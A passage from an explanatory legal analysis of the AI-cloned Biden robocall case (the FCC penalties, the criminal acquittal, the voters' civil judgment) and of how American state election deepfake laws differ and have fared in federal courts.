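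### A $6 million penalty for the caller ID

The FCC punished Kramer under a different law, the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009. The act makes it illegal to knowingly cause caller ID to show misleading or inaccurate information with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. Changing the displayed number, known as spoofing, is legal without one of those intentions.

Kramer plainly acted knowingly, because he chose Sullivan's number and told Voice Broadcasting to use it. The number was inaccurate because it belonged to someone who had no part in the calls. Most of the FCC's reasoning therefore concerned intent.

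Fraud ordinarily has five legal elements: the statement must be false and material, the speaker must know it is false and intend to deceive, and the victim must rely on it. The FCC required only the first four because it read the caller ID statute as punishing intent to defraud, whether or not the fraud succeeds. The lack of a reliance requirement counted against Minnesota's ban on false voting information. The caller ID statute avoids some of this difficulty because it regulates the false number, and the false message serves mainly as evidence of the caller's intent.

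The FCC found that the call falsely implied that Biden had recorded it, that voting in the primary would prevent people from voting in November, and that calling Sullivan would remove them from the call list. The agency also found that Kramer intended to harm Sullivan as well as the voters. He told investigators that using her number was "a deliberate move by me" and that he expected people to call it.

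The agency calculated the penalty in three steps:

- It checked a sample of 3,000 of the 9,581 calls and confirmed that each had displayed Sullivan's number.
- It applied its usual base penalty for mass spoofing, $1,000 a call, which gave $3 million.
- It doubled that figure because the violations were intentional, egregious and substantially harmful, which gave $6 million.

Charging the same $2,000 for every call would have produced about $19.2 million. The FCC was far below the legal maximum of $14,067 per violation. Kramer confirmed by email that he had received the proposed penalty in May 2024 but offered no defence, and the FCC issued its final order on 30 September. Commissioner Nathan Simington dissented.

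This penalty required a spoofed number. The FCC acknowledged that a violation of the Truth in Caller ID Act does not depend on what the caller says. The cloned voice helped prove Kramer's intent and justify doubling the penalty, but he would not have broken that statute if he had sent the same recording from his own number. The agency thought the trick needed both the cloned voice and the spoofed number, since a presidential message from Kramer's own phone would have been less believable. That may be true of a president, but the cloned voice of a state legislative candidate might be believable from an unfamiliar local number, which anyone can rent.

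The robocall would still have been unlawful if Steve Kramer had used his own number. The TCPA's consent rules would have applied, and so would a New Hampshire law against misrepresenting where a political call comes from. But the FCC would have had no legal basis for its largest penalty in the case, which was for caller ID spoofing.

### Why Kramer can decline to pay the FCC

Kramer refused to pay, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court made clear that he did not yet have to. *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.* (2026) concerned penalties of about $57 million against AT&T and $47 million against Verizon for failing to protect customers' location data. The companies argued that the FCC had violated their right to a jury. The Court ruled against them eight to one, but it reasoned that a forfeiture order does not oblige anybody to pay, which greatly weakened the agency's orders.

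Chief Justice John Roberts explained that the FCC cannot seize property to collect on an unpaid order, that the debt earns no interest, and that the agency may not hold the order against the recipient in its other proceedings. The order's only legal effect is that the Justice Department may sue for the money within five years, though it may choose not to. If it sues, the government must prove its case to a jury from the beginning, and the defendant can dispute both the FCC's reading of the law and its findings of fact.

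The FCC used the same procedure against Kramer, so the Justice Department has until late September 2029 to sue him. No such suit is publicly known. The department has sued robocallers before, including a white supremacist in Montana, as Law360's *DOJ Sues To Collect FCC's $9.9M Fine From Racist Robocaller* reported. The evidence against Kramer would be strong because of what he told investigators about the number, but a jury would also hear his explanation that he meant the calls as a warning.

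It is harder to judge whether a suit is likely. The department would have to weigh its resources, the evidence and its other priorities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Forfeiture Regime, Clarifying Limits of Jarkesy* (2026) that collection suits "may take years to materialize, if at all". The firm still regards the decision as a victory for the FCC, because companies that depend on the agency's goodwill have reasons to settle. Those reasons apply less to a consultant who needs no licence from the FCC.

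### Lingo Telecom's $1 million settlement

Lingo's position was different because a telephone company cannot easily ignore its regulator. American carriers use STIR/SHAKEN, a system in which the company that puts a call onto the network attaches a digital label showing how confident it is that the caller has the right to use the displayed number. According to the FCC (2024), Lingo gave Kramer's calls the highest rating, making other companies less likely to detect that the number might be false.

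The agency acted faster against Lingo than against anyone else. On 6 February 2024, sixteen days after the calls, it ordered the company to stop carrying illegal robocalls. It also told all other American voice providers that they could block all of Lingo's traffic if Lingo failed to act within 48 hours. Losing its connection to other networks would threaten a phone company's business, so this was a serious sanction even before fines were discussed.

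In May the FCC proposed fining Lingo $2 million for failing to verify caller ID information properly. Lingo settled in August for $1 million and agreed to follow strict caller ID rules and to check its customers, and the companies that send it traffic, more thoroughly. Rosenworcel later said the company had paid. Lingo's offence did not depend on AI, since the false rating would have broken the same rules if a human impressionist had recorded the message.

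### The acquittal

New Hampshire prosecutors charged Kramer with 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 misdemeanour counts of impersonating a candidate. Several county attorneys had brought the cases, which were tried together in Belknap County in June 2025. He faced decades in prison, but the jury acquitted him on all 22 counts, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*.

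Kramer admitted arranging the calls, so the trial was about whether they broke the law. According to AP, he argued that the voter suppression law did not cover the primary because it was a meaningless straw poll. The Democratic National Committee had moved New Hampshire from its traditional early place in the calendar, and the state had voted early anyway. Prosecutors could reply that the party's national convention eventually seated the state's delegates.

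He also testified that the calls were a wake-up call about AI, and described making them as "my one good deed this year". He presented the calls to jurors as a demonstration, while prosecutors saw an attempt to stop people voting. His explanation fits poorly with his conduct in the first weeks. On the Monday after the calls, he texted the magician a news story about them with the message "shhhhhhh", and the magician later said Kramer had asked him to delete their emails. Kramer did eventually own up and give regulators a full interview, but only after the magician had spoken to NBC News.

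The impersonation counts also had weaknesses. Biden had neither put his name on the ballot nor campaigned in the state, so jurors could doubt that he was a candidate there, and the recording never gave his name. Juries don't give reasons, so we can't know which of these points persuaded the jurors. The acquittal is therefore weak evidence that state impersonation laws cannot be applied to AI voices. In an ordinary primary with the candidate on the ballot, a prosecutor would face neither the straw-poll argument nor the doubt about candidacy.

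### The voters' lawsuit

The League of Women Voters, its New Hampshire branch and three voters who had received the call sued Kramer, Lingo, Life and Voice Broadcasting in federal court in March 2024. They relied on the TCPA, two New Hampshire laws on political calls, and section 11(b) of the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which forbids attempts to intimidate, threaten or coerce people for voting.

The Voting Rights Act claim was the most ambitious, because the message was deceptive but contained no open threat. The plaintiffs argued that it carried an implied threat that people who voted on Tuesday would lose their vote in November. The Coolidge Reagan Foundation's *Response in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Objections* (2024) called this a "baseless attempt to twist" a law against racist political violence into a weapon against partisan opponents. Newsday reported that the Justice Department, then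 under Biden, filed a statement supporting the voters' right to sue. At an early stage, the court held that the complaint plausibly described an attempt to intimidate or coerce. The foundation's objection still has some force, because a broad reading of that holding could treat many false claims about voting rules as threats.

The three companies then settled. Lingo left the case in March 2025, and Life and Voice Broadcasting accepted a *Consent Judgment* (2025) that spring. Kramer never responded, so the court entered a default, which means it treated the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true.

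In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), Magistrate Judge Talesha Saint-Marc found Kramer liable on all four claims. He had not dialled anyone himself, but he was responsible under the TCPA for the firms that did so on his behalf. He had broken one state law by leaving out who was behind the message and who had paid for it, and another by misrepresenting where the call came from, through both the false number and the imitation of Biden. Unlike the federal caller ID statute, that second state law treats the fake voice itself as a violation.

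All three voters had realized the call was fake and had voted, but they could still recover damages because these laws set fixed amounts. Each voter was entitled to $500 under the TCPA and $1,000 under each of the two state laws, a total of $2,500. The magistrate judge recommended tripling this to $7,500 per voter, or $22,500 in all, because Kramer had acted knowingly. She treated the FCC's findings as persuasive evidence of that. Kramer filed no objection, and Judge Steven McAuliffe approved the recommendations in an *Order* (2025) dated 20 November.

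The order also bars Kramer permanently, anywhere in the United States, from several kinds of conduct:

- running deceptive and coercive robocall schemes that try to frighten registered voters out of voting;
- using an automated dialling system for election calls in which an altered recording puts words in someone's mouth without their consent;
- causing false caller ID on calls about elections or candidates;
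- sending prerecorded political messages that do not identify, within 30 seconds, who is behind them and who paid;
- knowingly misrepresenting the origin of a call about a candidate, party or ballot measure.

The plaintiffs had asked for a general order to obey the relevant statutes, but the magistrate judge thought that too vague to enforce and used more specific wording. Her clause on faked recordings may have a gap because it uses the TCPA's definition of an automated dialling system, which the Supreme Court read narrowly in Facebook v. Duguid (2021) to mean equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator. Kramer gave his calling firm a list of voters, so that clause might not apply if he did the same again, although the others probably would.

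The League of Women Voters called the case a "critical precedent" in a joint statement with its lawyers on the judgment. That overstates its value as precedent. Kramer contested nothing, so no lawyer for him tested the plaintiffs' legal theories. Courts also disagree about whether private people may sue under section 11(b) or only the attorney general may, and the magistrate judge assumed that private people could without deciding the question. The earlier ruling that the calls could amount to intimidation is more useful to future plaintiffs, because the companies had argued against it.

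Kramer told AP that he would not pay the voters either. "I never responded to them because I was already acquitted on 22 counts," he wrote. But his acquittal does not protect him from a civil claim. It means only that prosecutors failed to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil plaintiff has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. His legal position is also much weaker here than with the FCC, because the $22,500 is a court judgment he is legally bound to pay, while the FCC's $6 million fine is so far only a basis for a lawsuit.

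### Who faced no penalty

| Person or company | Part in the call | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Steve Kramer | Wrote the script, chose the number and ordered the calls | Acquitted; $6 million FCC order unpaid; $22,500 judgment and a nationwide injunction |
| The magician | Made the audio for $150 | None publicly known |
| ElevenLabs | Supplied the voice software | None in any of these proceedings |
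| Voice Broadcasting and Life | Placed the calls | State demand that Life stop; consent judgment in the voters' lawsuit |
| Lingo Telecom | Put calls onto the telephone network | $1 million FCC settlement; separate settlement with the voters |

The gaps in the table follow from the laws that regulators and plaintiffs used. The caller ID statute covers people who cause a false number to appear, and the TCPA covers people who initiate calls. The magician did neither, and Kramer said he had not known how Kramer would use the recording. ElevenLabs was further removed still, since it had no contact with the phone network. Yet the text that went through its software mentioned a primary, the coming Tuesday and Donald Trump, and told Democrats to hold back their votes. The company had more information about the purpose of the audio than Lingo, whose penalty was for mislabelling a phone number. (ElevenLabs's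 present rules on political voices are a separate matter.)

No later FCC penalty over a cloned candidate's voice is widely known, and the Kramer case remains the standard American example. The lack of later penalties is weak evidence that such calls are rare. This one came to light quickly because it imitated a sitting president and because the spoofed number belonged to a party veteran, who took the callbacks herself and alerted the attorney general the next morning. A call to a few hundred voters in a local candidate's voice, from an unfamiliar number, could easily go unreported.

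## What do American election deepfake laws require?

Election deepfake laws regulate the fake itself, whether it appears in a phone call, a television ad or a social media post, whereas the rules applied to Steve Kramer mostly concerned telephones. Route Fifty's *States Try to Stop Political Deepfake Videos* (2019) reported that Texas was the first state to make political deepfake videos a crime, under a law that took effect that September. Most states now have an election deepfake law.

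### How many states, and which kind of law

MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, counted 31 states with election deepfake laws in July 2026 in *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that 29 were in effect in August because courts had permanently blocked California's and Hawaii's laws. Ballotpedia had counted 28 states in January. Totals vary slightly with what each organization treats as an election law, but the number of laws has grown. Public Citizen's *Tracker* lists new laws in Tennessee, Maine, Vermont, Maryland and Louisiana in the first half of 2026, and a new California law, AB 502, in September.

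According to Public Citizen, the laws have had bipartisan support in every state that passed one. Many other bills have failed. Governors vetoed bills in Louisiana in 2024 and Virginia in 2025. Louisiana passed a different bill in 2026, but Virginia's next attempt failed. Massachusetts had a temporary law that expired in February 2025. Its House passed two replacements in February 2026, but the Senate did not act on them, so the state had no such law for the midterms (Curi and Deehan, *As states ban political deepfakes, Mass. lawmakers lag behind*, 2026).

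As of August, only Maryland, Minnesota and Texas prohibited deceptive deepfakes outright, and Maryland's ban applies all year. MultiState appears to be mistaken in including Oregon in this group. The Oregon Legislature's summary of *SB 1571* (2024), which regulates synthetic media in campaign communications, describes a disclosure requirement with a civil penalty of up to $10,000, as does Jefferson Public Radio's *Over-the-top AI campaign ads will test Oregon disclosure law* (2026). Most of the remaining states also require labels.

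Utah has a disclosure law but may move towards prohibition. In August 2026 a state senator proposed banning realistic political deepfakes for 45 days before a convention, primary or general election (Balderree, *Prohibiting AI Election Interference*, 2026).

### Four statutes side by side

Texas, Minnesota, Arizona and Colorado regulate election deepfakes in very different ways. The Texas law, which National Law Review reproduces, creates a criminal offence in the same section of the election code as the ban on misrepresenting a message's source that *Ex parte Stafford* struck down. Minnesota's *609.771 Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election* is also criminal. Arizona passed two civil laws in 2024. *16-1024. Deepfakes; candidates; exemptions; civil liability; definitions* requires labels, and *16-1023. Digital impersonation of candidate or other person; relief; applicability; definitions*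 lets the person depicted go to court. Colorado's *House Bill 24-1147* (2024) has the most detailed label rules of the four.

| | Texas | Minnesota | Arizona | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content covered | Video of a real person doing something that did not happen | Realistic video, audio or images of any individual | Realistic video, audio or images of a candidate; the impersonation law also protects any Arizona citizen | AI-made video, audio or images in messages about a candidate or officeholder |
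| State of mind | Intent to deceive, and to injure a candidate or influence the result | Knowledge or recklessness about whether it is fake, plus intent to injure a candidate or influence the result | For the label law, knowledge that it is false and intent to injure the candidate's reputation | Knowledge or recklessness about the fact that the candidate never said or did it |
| Election window | 30 days | 90 days before a party's nominating convention; from the start of absentee voting before other elections | 90 days for labels; 180 days for a candidate seeking a quick ruling | 60 days before a primary, 90 before a general election |
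| Is a labelled fake legal? | No exception for labels | No exception for labels | Yes, if the label is clear and conspicuous | Yes, if the wording, size and metadata all comply |
| Who can act | Prosecutors | Prosecutors; the person depicted or an injured candidate can seek an injunction | Only the person depicted can sue for impersonation | Anyone can file a complaint; the candidate depicted can sue |
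| Main penalty | Up to a year in jail and a $4,000 fine | Usually up to 90 days in jail or a $1,000 fine, or both; loss of nomination or office | $10 a day, then $25 a day; a court declaration | At least $100, or at least 10% of the money spent on promotion; damages |

### Which fakes count

Texas's election deepfake law covers only video, so it does not apply to a cloned voice on the phone or a doctored photograph. A bill to add images, audio and written text failed in the Texas Legislature in 2025.

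Colorado's law applies only if the content looks real and generative AI has changed the meaning a reasonable person would take from it, so a campaign can sharpen a blurry photograph without adding a label.

Minnesota's and Colorado's laws both exclude fakes that depend mainly on a human impersonator. A skilled mimic could read the script in case A, the call announcing the wrong voting day, without breaking either law. This is a weakness of writing laws around a technology, since the effect on voters would be the same.

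The statutes also differ in whose likeness they cover. Arizona's label law covers only candidates on the ballot. Minnesota's law covers any individual, so it could apply to a fake video of a popular football coach endorsing someone for governor. The Texas law could also apply to such a video.

### Knowledge, intent and consent

None of the four states punishes a voter who shares a fake honestly believing it is real. They differ more over people who know it is fake. The Texas offence covers only someone who both creates the video and causes its publication, so a supporter who knowingly reposts somebody else's fake has probably not committed it. Minnesota punishes anyone who, with the required intent, knowingly or recklessly spreads a fake or agrees to spread it. Merely making a fake is not a crime there.

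Rothman gives the example of a candidate who approves a fake video of his own heroism. Minnesota's ban does not cover the video because he consented, and Arizona's label law does not apply because nobody intends to injure his reputation. Colorado's law has no exception for consent, so his campaign would have to label the video. On a literal reading, Texas could even prosecute the campaign if it published the video within 30 days of the election, since the video is deceptive and meant to influence the result. Colorado and Texas therefore protect voters from a deception that the candidate welcomes, while the other two laws mainly protect the candidate.

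### When the window opens

The most common ban window is 90 days, according to MultiState. Minnesota changed its law in 2024 and now applies a 90-day window only before a party's nominating convention. For primaries and general elections, the ban begins when absentee voting opens, 46 days before the vote, which was 18 September for the 2026 general election. The Minnesota Secretary of State's *Minnesota Law Regulating Election-Related Deep Fakes 2024* (2024) described the original law's 90-day window, and many summaries still give that figure.

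A ban that applies only shortly before an election restricts less speech but gives campaigns more time to spread fakes freely. The Texas ban covers only the last month, and the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 401*, a bill to remove that limit, failed in June 2025.

### What a label must contain

Arizona requires a "clear and conspicuous" disclosure that would tell a reasonable person that the media includes AI-generated content. Campaigns can choose the wording and type size, but a court may later find that the disclosure doesn't meet the standard.

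Colorado leaves much less to judgment. A video must carry a prescribed sentence saying that it has edited content and shows speech or conduct that "falsely appears to be authentic or truthful". The lettering must be at least as large as the largest other text in the ad. In an audio ad, a speaker must read the sentence at the beginning and the end, at the same pitch, speed and volume as most of the recording. Audio ads longer than two minutes must also repeat it at least once a minute.

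Colorado's wording is more useful to a viewer than "AI-generated" because campaigns also use AI for harmless things such as background scenery. A label that mentions only the technology does not show whether the candidate really spoke.

The file's metadata, the descriptive information stored with it, must also include the same disclosure, the name of the AI tool, and the date and time of creation. As far as technically feasible, this information should be hard for later users to remove. Social networks often strip metadata when people upload files, but where it survives, it could help an investigator trace an ad to a particular company's software. Utah also requires details such as who made the deepfake, when, and how they edited it, according to Axios.

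### Satire, news, platforms and toolmakers

Colorado and Arizona expressly exempt satire and parody. Minnesota and Texas do not, so a parodist there has to argue that no reasonable person would believe the video or that nobody intended to deceive. The case C video, which shows a candidate singing on a throne of parking tickets, should be legal under all four states' laws.

Realistic satire is harder to judge. Axios' *Democrats eye 2027 crackdown on AI in election ads* (2026) described a "satirical" ad in Kentucky that used AI-generated videos and accused the Republican congressman Thomas Massie of being in a "throuple" with two Democratic congresswomen. If a campaign can avoid a label by calling an attack satirical, the exemption could cover many of the ads that legislators wanted to regulate. Arizona's impersonation law has an even broader exclusion for "commentary" and "criticism", and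 most attack ads could be described as one or the other.

News organizations need to show fakes to debunk them. Colorado lets broadcasters do so if they make clear that the material's authenticity is in question, and it has a similar exemption for newspapers and news websites. Minnesota has no news exemption, so a reporter there would have to rely on not intending to injure a candidate or influence the election.

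Colorado exempts stations that carry paid ads, and Minnesota exempts broadcasters when federal law requires them to carry a candidate's ad. Colorado and Arizona exempt platforms for content that other people supply, and they exempt companies whose technology somebody used to make the fake. Colorado requires the metadata to name the AI tool, but because of this exemption the tool's maker has no duty under the law.

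### Who can go to court

In most states the candidate depicted can sue whoever paid for the ad, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). In Maryland only the state can enforce the law. The Texas section likewise creates a criminal offence and gives the candidate no right to sue.

Arizona's impersonation law gives the candidate a faster but weaker remedy. He can ask a court to declare that the recording is a digital impersonation, and the judge must rule within two working days of receiving the papers. He must prove his case by clear and convincing evidence, and show either that the publisher didn't reasonably disclose that the recording was fake or that this would not be obvious to a reasonable person. The law does not let a public figure win damages or an order to take the recording down. If the fake is a paid ad, he can sue only the people who originated,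 ordered, placed or paid for it.

A declaration may still be useful, because the candidate can show it to journalists, broadcasters and platforms while people are still voting. The preliminary finding has no weight later in the case, which limits the damage if a judge who has only two days to rule makes a mistake. Arizona's approach is the most cautious of the four about free speech, but its success depends on whether people who saw the fake hear about the ruling.

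### The same ad in four states

Suppose the campaign in case B launches its ad 45 days before an election for governor instead of three weeks before. The ad has the same small grey label, and the campaign spends $200,000 to run it every day until the vote.

In Texas, the campaign could run the ad for two weeks and then withdraw it without committing an offence, because the 30-day window would not have opened. If it keeps the ad on air into the last month before the election, prosecutors can bring a case, and the label would be only evidence that nobody intended to deceive.

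In Minnesota, the ban applies because absentee voting opened the day before the launch. The campaign might argue that no reasonable person would believe a labelled confession, but that argument is weak because the label is in faint type at the bottom of the screen. The opponent can immediately ask a judge for an injunction. If a jury convicts the rival, and he is a candidate for state or local office, the court must declare that he has forfeited his nomination or office, which matters much more to a politician than a $1,000 fine.

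In Arizona, a campaign owes a daily penalty if the small label on its ad isn't clear and conspicuous. The penalty is the same as for late campaign finance reports. The Arizona Legislature's *16-937. Failure to file; penalties; notice; suspension* sets it at $10 a day for the first 15 days and $25 a day afterwards, or $900 for a 45-day run. A campaign with a $200,000 advertising budget could treat that as a minor expense. The opponent could also seek a court declaration, but the campaign would reply that its ad is criticism.

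In Colorado, the ad is illegal even if every viewer notices the label, because the label's wording is wrong, its type is too small and the metadata does not name the tool. The minimum penalty is 10% of the spending on the ad, which is $20,000 here, and the hearing officer can raise it to deter future violations. The opponent can also sue for an injunction, damages and legal fees. If the campaign fixes the label and metadata, it can legally show the same invented confession in Colorado, but Minnesota would still treat it as a crime.

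The Texas law does not apply to the robocall in case A because it does not cover audio. Arizona's label law probably doesn't apply either, because a false voting date is not meant to injure the candidate's reputation. Minnesota and Colorado could both pursue the consultant, though neither could realistically stop a call made the evening before the vote.

### Bills in Congress

No federal statute requires a label on an AI-generated campaign ad or specifically prohibits deceptive ones. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed several bills in August, none of which had advanced beyond introduction:

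- The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, sponsored by Senator Amy Klobuchar and Representative Julie Johnson, would ban materially deceptive AI media about federal candidates if the distributor intends to influence an election or raise money.
- Senator Jeff Merkley's FAIR Elections Act would prohibit distributing false AI-generated election media, with exceptions for news coverage.
- Representative Joseph Morelle's AI Transparency in Elections Act would require a clear statement on ads with substantially AI-generated images, audio or video, and would leave the details to the FEC.

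Senator Schiff's AI Ads Act was at the same stage and would extend the existing ban on posing as another campaign. Under Morelle's bill, the new rules would depend on an agency that had no quorum for the whole 2026 campaign.

Representative Shontel Brown, an Ohio Democrat, introduced another labelling bill, the Securing Elections from AI Deception Act, in October 2026. Her announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, described a national label requirement. Under an earlier version, the FTC would have enforced the law instead of the FEC, according to the Benton Institute's *Rep Shontel Brown Introduces Legislation to Protect Elections from AI Deception*. That version would have covered federal, state and local elections, and banned the use of AI to deprive or defraud people of their right to vote. The ban is much closer to case A than a labelling rule, since a caller who wants people to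 miss an election is unlikely to add a label.

This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills that have not passed by then lapse. In May, Axios reported that House Democrats planned to push legislation on AI in political ads in 2027 if they won control of the chamber.

### The FCC's proposal for television and radio

The FCC came closer to a national rule in July 2024, when it proposed requiring disclosure of AI-generated content in political ads on television and radio. The commissioners approved the proposal 3–2 on party lines, according to Akin's *FCC Continues Focus on AI, Targeting Robocalls and Political Advertisements* (2024). That vote only opened the proposal to public comment.

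The law firm Pillsbury pointed out that the rule would cover any use of AI, while most state disclosure laws cover only deceptive uses. An ad with AI-generated scenery and one with an invented confession would both need a disclosure, which would make the disclosure less informative. Pillsbury also warned that an ad might need separate federal and state labels, leaving little room for its message. The rule also would not have applied everywhere that campaigns advertise, as an act of Congress could.

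Brendan Carr, then a Republican FCC commissioner, called the idea "a recipe for chaos", according to TV Technology's *FCC Takes First Step in Effort to Require Disclosure of AI-Generated Content*. He also accused the agency of helping the Democratic National Committee change the rules shortly before an election in his *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr, Dissenting* (2024).

The FCC is not known to have adopted the rule, and Carr now chairs the agency. In March 2026 he reported in the *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (2026) that it had cut roughly 1,274 rule provisions in a year, so he is unlikely to revive one he opposed. In a state without its own law, such as Massachusetts or North Carolina, the campaign in case B could therefore remove even the small grey label without breaking any rule written for deepfakes.

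## Why have courts blocked some of these laws and left others standing?

Federal judges have ruled on election deepfake laws from four states. They blocked two California laws and one each in Hawaii and Montana, though mostly only for the people who sued. Minnesota's ban remains in force because its challengers waited too long or could not show that it threatened them. Neither Minnesota ruling decided whether the ban is constitutional.

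| Law | Outcome | Legal ground | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839, on people who post deceptive election media | Permanently blocked, August 2025 | First Amendment and vagueness | The three plaintiffs |
| California AB 2655, on large platforms | Permanently blocked, August 2025 | Section 230 | X and Rumble |
| Hawaii Act 191 | Permanently blocked, January 2026 | First Amendment and vagueness | Not limited to the plaintiffs |
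| Montana SB 25 | Provisionally blocked, September 2026 | Probable First Amendment violation | One political committee and its treasurer |
| Minnesota's ban, challenged by Kohls and Franson | Injunction refused; appeal lost, February 2026 | Lack of standing and delay | Nobody |
| Minnesota's ban, challenged by X | Section 230 claim dismissed, December 2025 | Lack of standing | Nobody |

### California's two laws

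California adopted both laws in September 2024, two months after Christopher Kohls posted his parody video with a faked Kamala Harris voice-over. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom had said manipulating a voice in this way "should be illegal".

AB 2839 applied to people who posted or reposted deceptive media. It covered realistic fakes that were reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, and fakes about election officials or voting machines that could undermine confidence in a result. Kohls challenged the law along with the satirical website The Babylon Bee and Kelly Chang Rickert, who also posts political humour. The federal judge John Mendez ruled for all three in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025).

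Mendez accepted that California has a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, and cited the fake Biden robocalls as an example of the danger. But he held that the law failed strict scrutiny because it covered far more than fraud or defamation, and because the state had not shown that less restrictive measures would not work.

Mendez also found the law unconstitutionally vague because people could not tell in advance what it prohibited. He gave the example of an AI video of a candidate calling for open borders. It might please her supporters and offend everyone else, so nobody could say whether it was likely to harm her. California's lawyers also had trouble applying the law to the Harris video. In 2024 they told Mendez that a voter could have believed it was real. In 2025 they argued that parody fell outside the law, but when he asked whether the law covered the video,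 the state's lawyer took no position.

The order protects only the three plaintiffs from California's enforcement of AB 2839. Anyone else the state pursues could rely on Mendez's reasoning, but another trial judge would not have to follow it. According to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta*, written by the lawyers who represented Kohls, California did not appeal the provisional order of October 2024. It did appeal the final one, which gives the Ninth Circuit a chance to settle the question for nine western states.

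In a separate judgment, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled on different grounds against AB 2655, which required platforms with at least a million users to block or label election deepfakes. The court held that Section 230 overrides the law, for reasons Mendez had given at a hearing on 5 August 2025. He did not decide whether AB 2655 also violated the First Amendment, and his ruling covered only the two platforms that had sued, according to Legal Newsline. California had asked him to limit it to X and Rumble, and a lawyer for Kohls said they would try to extend the protection to other sites such as Facebook, The Washington Stand reported.

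This ruling is narrower than the one on AB 2839. Congress could amend Section 230, which already does not protect the person who made the fake.

### Hawaii's nine-month ban

Hawaii's Act 191, also passed in 2024, made it a crime to recklessly distribute deceptive election media while disregarding the risk that it would harm a candidate or change how people voted. It applied for about nine months of every even-numbered year, from February until the general election. The Babylon Bee and Dawn O'Brien, a Honolulu resident with about 7,500 Facebook followers, sued in June 2025. O'Brien wanted to post AI images of Governor Josh Green holding signs with slogans such as "Satire and parody require labels", and another of Donald Trump endorsing Green.

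Hawaii first argued that the plaintiffs lacked standing, which requires a real injury that the court can remedy. People can challenge a law before anyone enforces it if they intend to say something that the Constitution arguably protects and the law arguably forbids, and they face a credible threat of prosecution. The state argued that Act 191 did not cover satire because no reasonable viewer would believe satire.

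In *The Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (2026), Judge Shanlyn Park of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii disagreed. Readers had mistaken Babylon Bee articles for real news, and fact-checkers had investigated them. Hawaii also never promised not to prosecute the plaintiffs. People have good reason to worry when a state says its law does not cover their speech but will not rule out prosecuting them.

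Park blocked the law on 30 January 2026, three days before it was due to apply again. Like Mendez, she accepted the state's interest in protecting elections but found the law much too broad and vague. It covered anything altered with "digital technology", which the legislature had not defined, and the state's lawyer conceded that the law could apply to a private message seen by one person. The legislative record also did not show that lawmakers had considered any less restrictive option.

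Park's order bars the attorney general, the Campaign Spending Commission and Honolulu's prosecutor from enforcing Act 191 against anyone. In May 2026 Hawaii agreed to settle and pay more than $118,000 in legal fees, according to *The Babylon Bee v. Lopez* by the Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative legal group that represented the plaintiffs. The settlement makes review by a higher court unlikely. Hawaii's legislature moved to replace the law in 2026. To meet Park's objections, a replacement would have to require actual harm, define its terms and leave room for satire.

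### Montana's law on damaging depictions

Montana's SB 25, passed in 2025, requires a prescribed disclaimer on some AI-generated campaign material in the 60 days before an election. According to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026), the law applies to depictions of a candidate or party meant to damage their reputation or otherwise mislead voters.

The case began with paper flyers for which Accountability in State Government, a political committee whose treasurer is the former Republican legislator Dan Bartel, altered photographs of three candidates. According to its lawyers in Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026), some candidates appeared with pride flags and pronoun pins to symbolize bills they had supported, and another was shown pumping ten-dollar bills out of a gas pump to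 criticize a vote to raise the gas tax.

Nobody would mistake the gas pump for a real scene, but a voter could easily believe a photograph of a politician wearing a pronoun pin, even though the committee says it was commenting on a voting record. The three candidates complained to Montana's Commissioner of Political Practices, who opened an investigation. Janet Ellis, the state senator who sponsored the law, defended it to KTVQ in *Montana law restricting AI generated political content heard in federal court*: "It doesn't prohibit that from going up. It just requires disclosure."

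Just before the hearing in August 2026, the commissioner said he would dismiss the complaints. The challengers' lawyer, quoted in Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client's AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire*, called this an attempt to avoid a ruling. Judge Susan Watters let the case continue anyway. On 16 September she granted a preliminary injunction, holding that SB 25 restricts speech based on content and viewpoint and is not narrowly tailored, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*.

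The injunction came seven weeks before the general election and let the committee run its planned ads (Lutey, 2026, *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*). The injunction protects only Bartel and his committee. Another group that mailed the same flyers without a disclaimer could still have faced an investigation, although it could have sought its own injunction. The ruling is also provisional, so Montana can still defend the law at the final stage of the case.

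### Why Minnesota's ban survived

Kohls also challenged Minnesota's ban over the same Harris video but lost. His co-plaintiff was Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator who had shared Elon Musk's repost of the video without the parody label.

Minnesota defines a deepfake as something so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, Chief Judge Colloton (2026) wrote for the Eighth Circuit that a video labelled as parody does not meet that definition, so Kohls was not at risk under the law and had no standing to challenge it. California's AB 2839, however, required the state's own disclaimer on parody that looked authentic, so Kohls's own label did not protect him there.

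Kohls also argued that the Minnesota law would discourage other people from sharing his work. But users had reposted the Harris video more than 240,000 times, and he offered no evidence that the law had deterred anyone.

Franson did have standing. Minnesota claimed that nobody would believe the video even without a label, but its own expert had testified that people often cannot tell whether such videos are real. There was also evidence that a sitting governor and a sitting US senator had thought the video was realistic.

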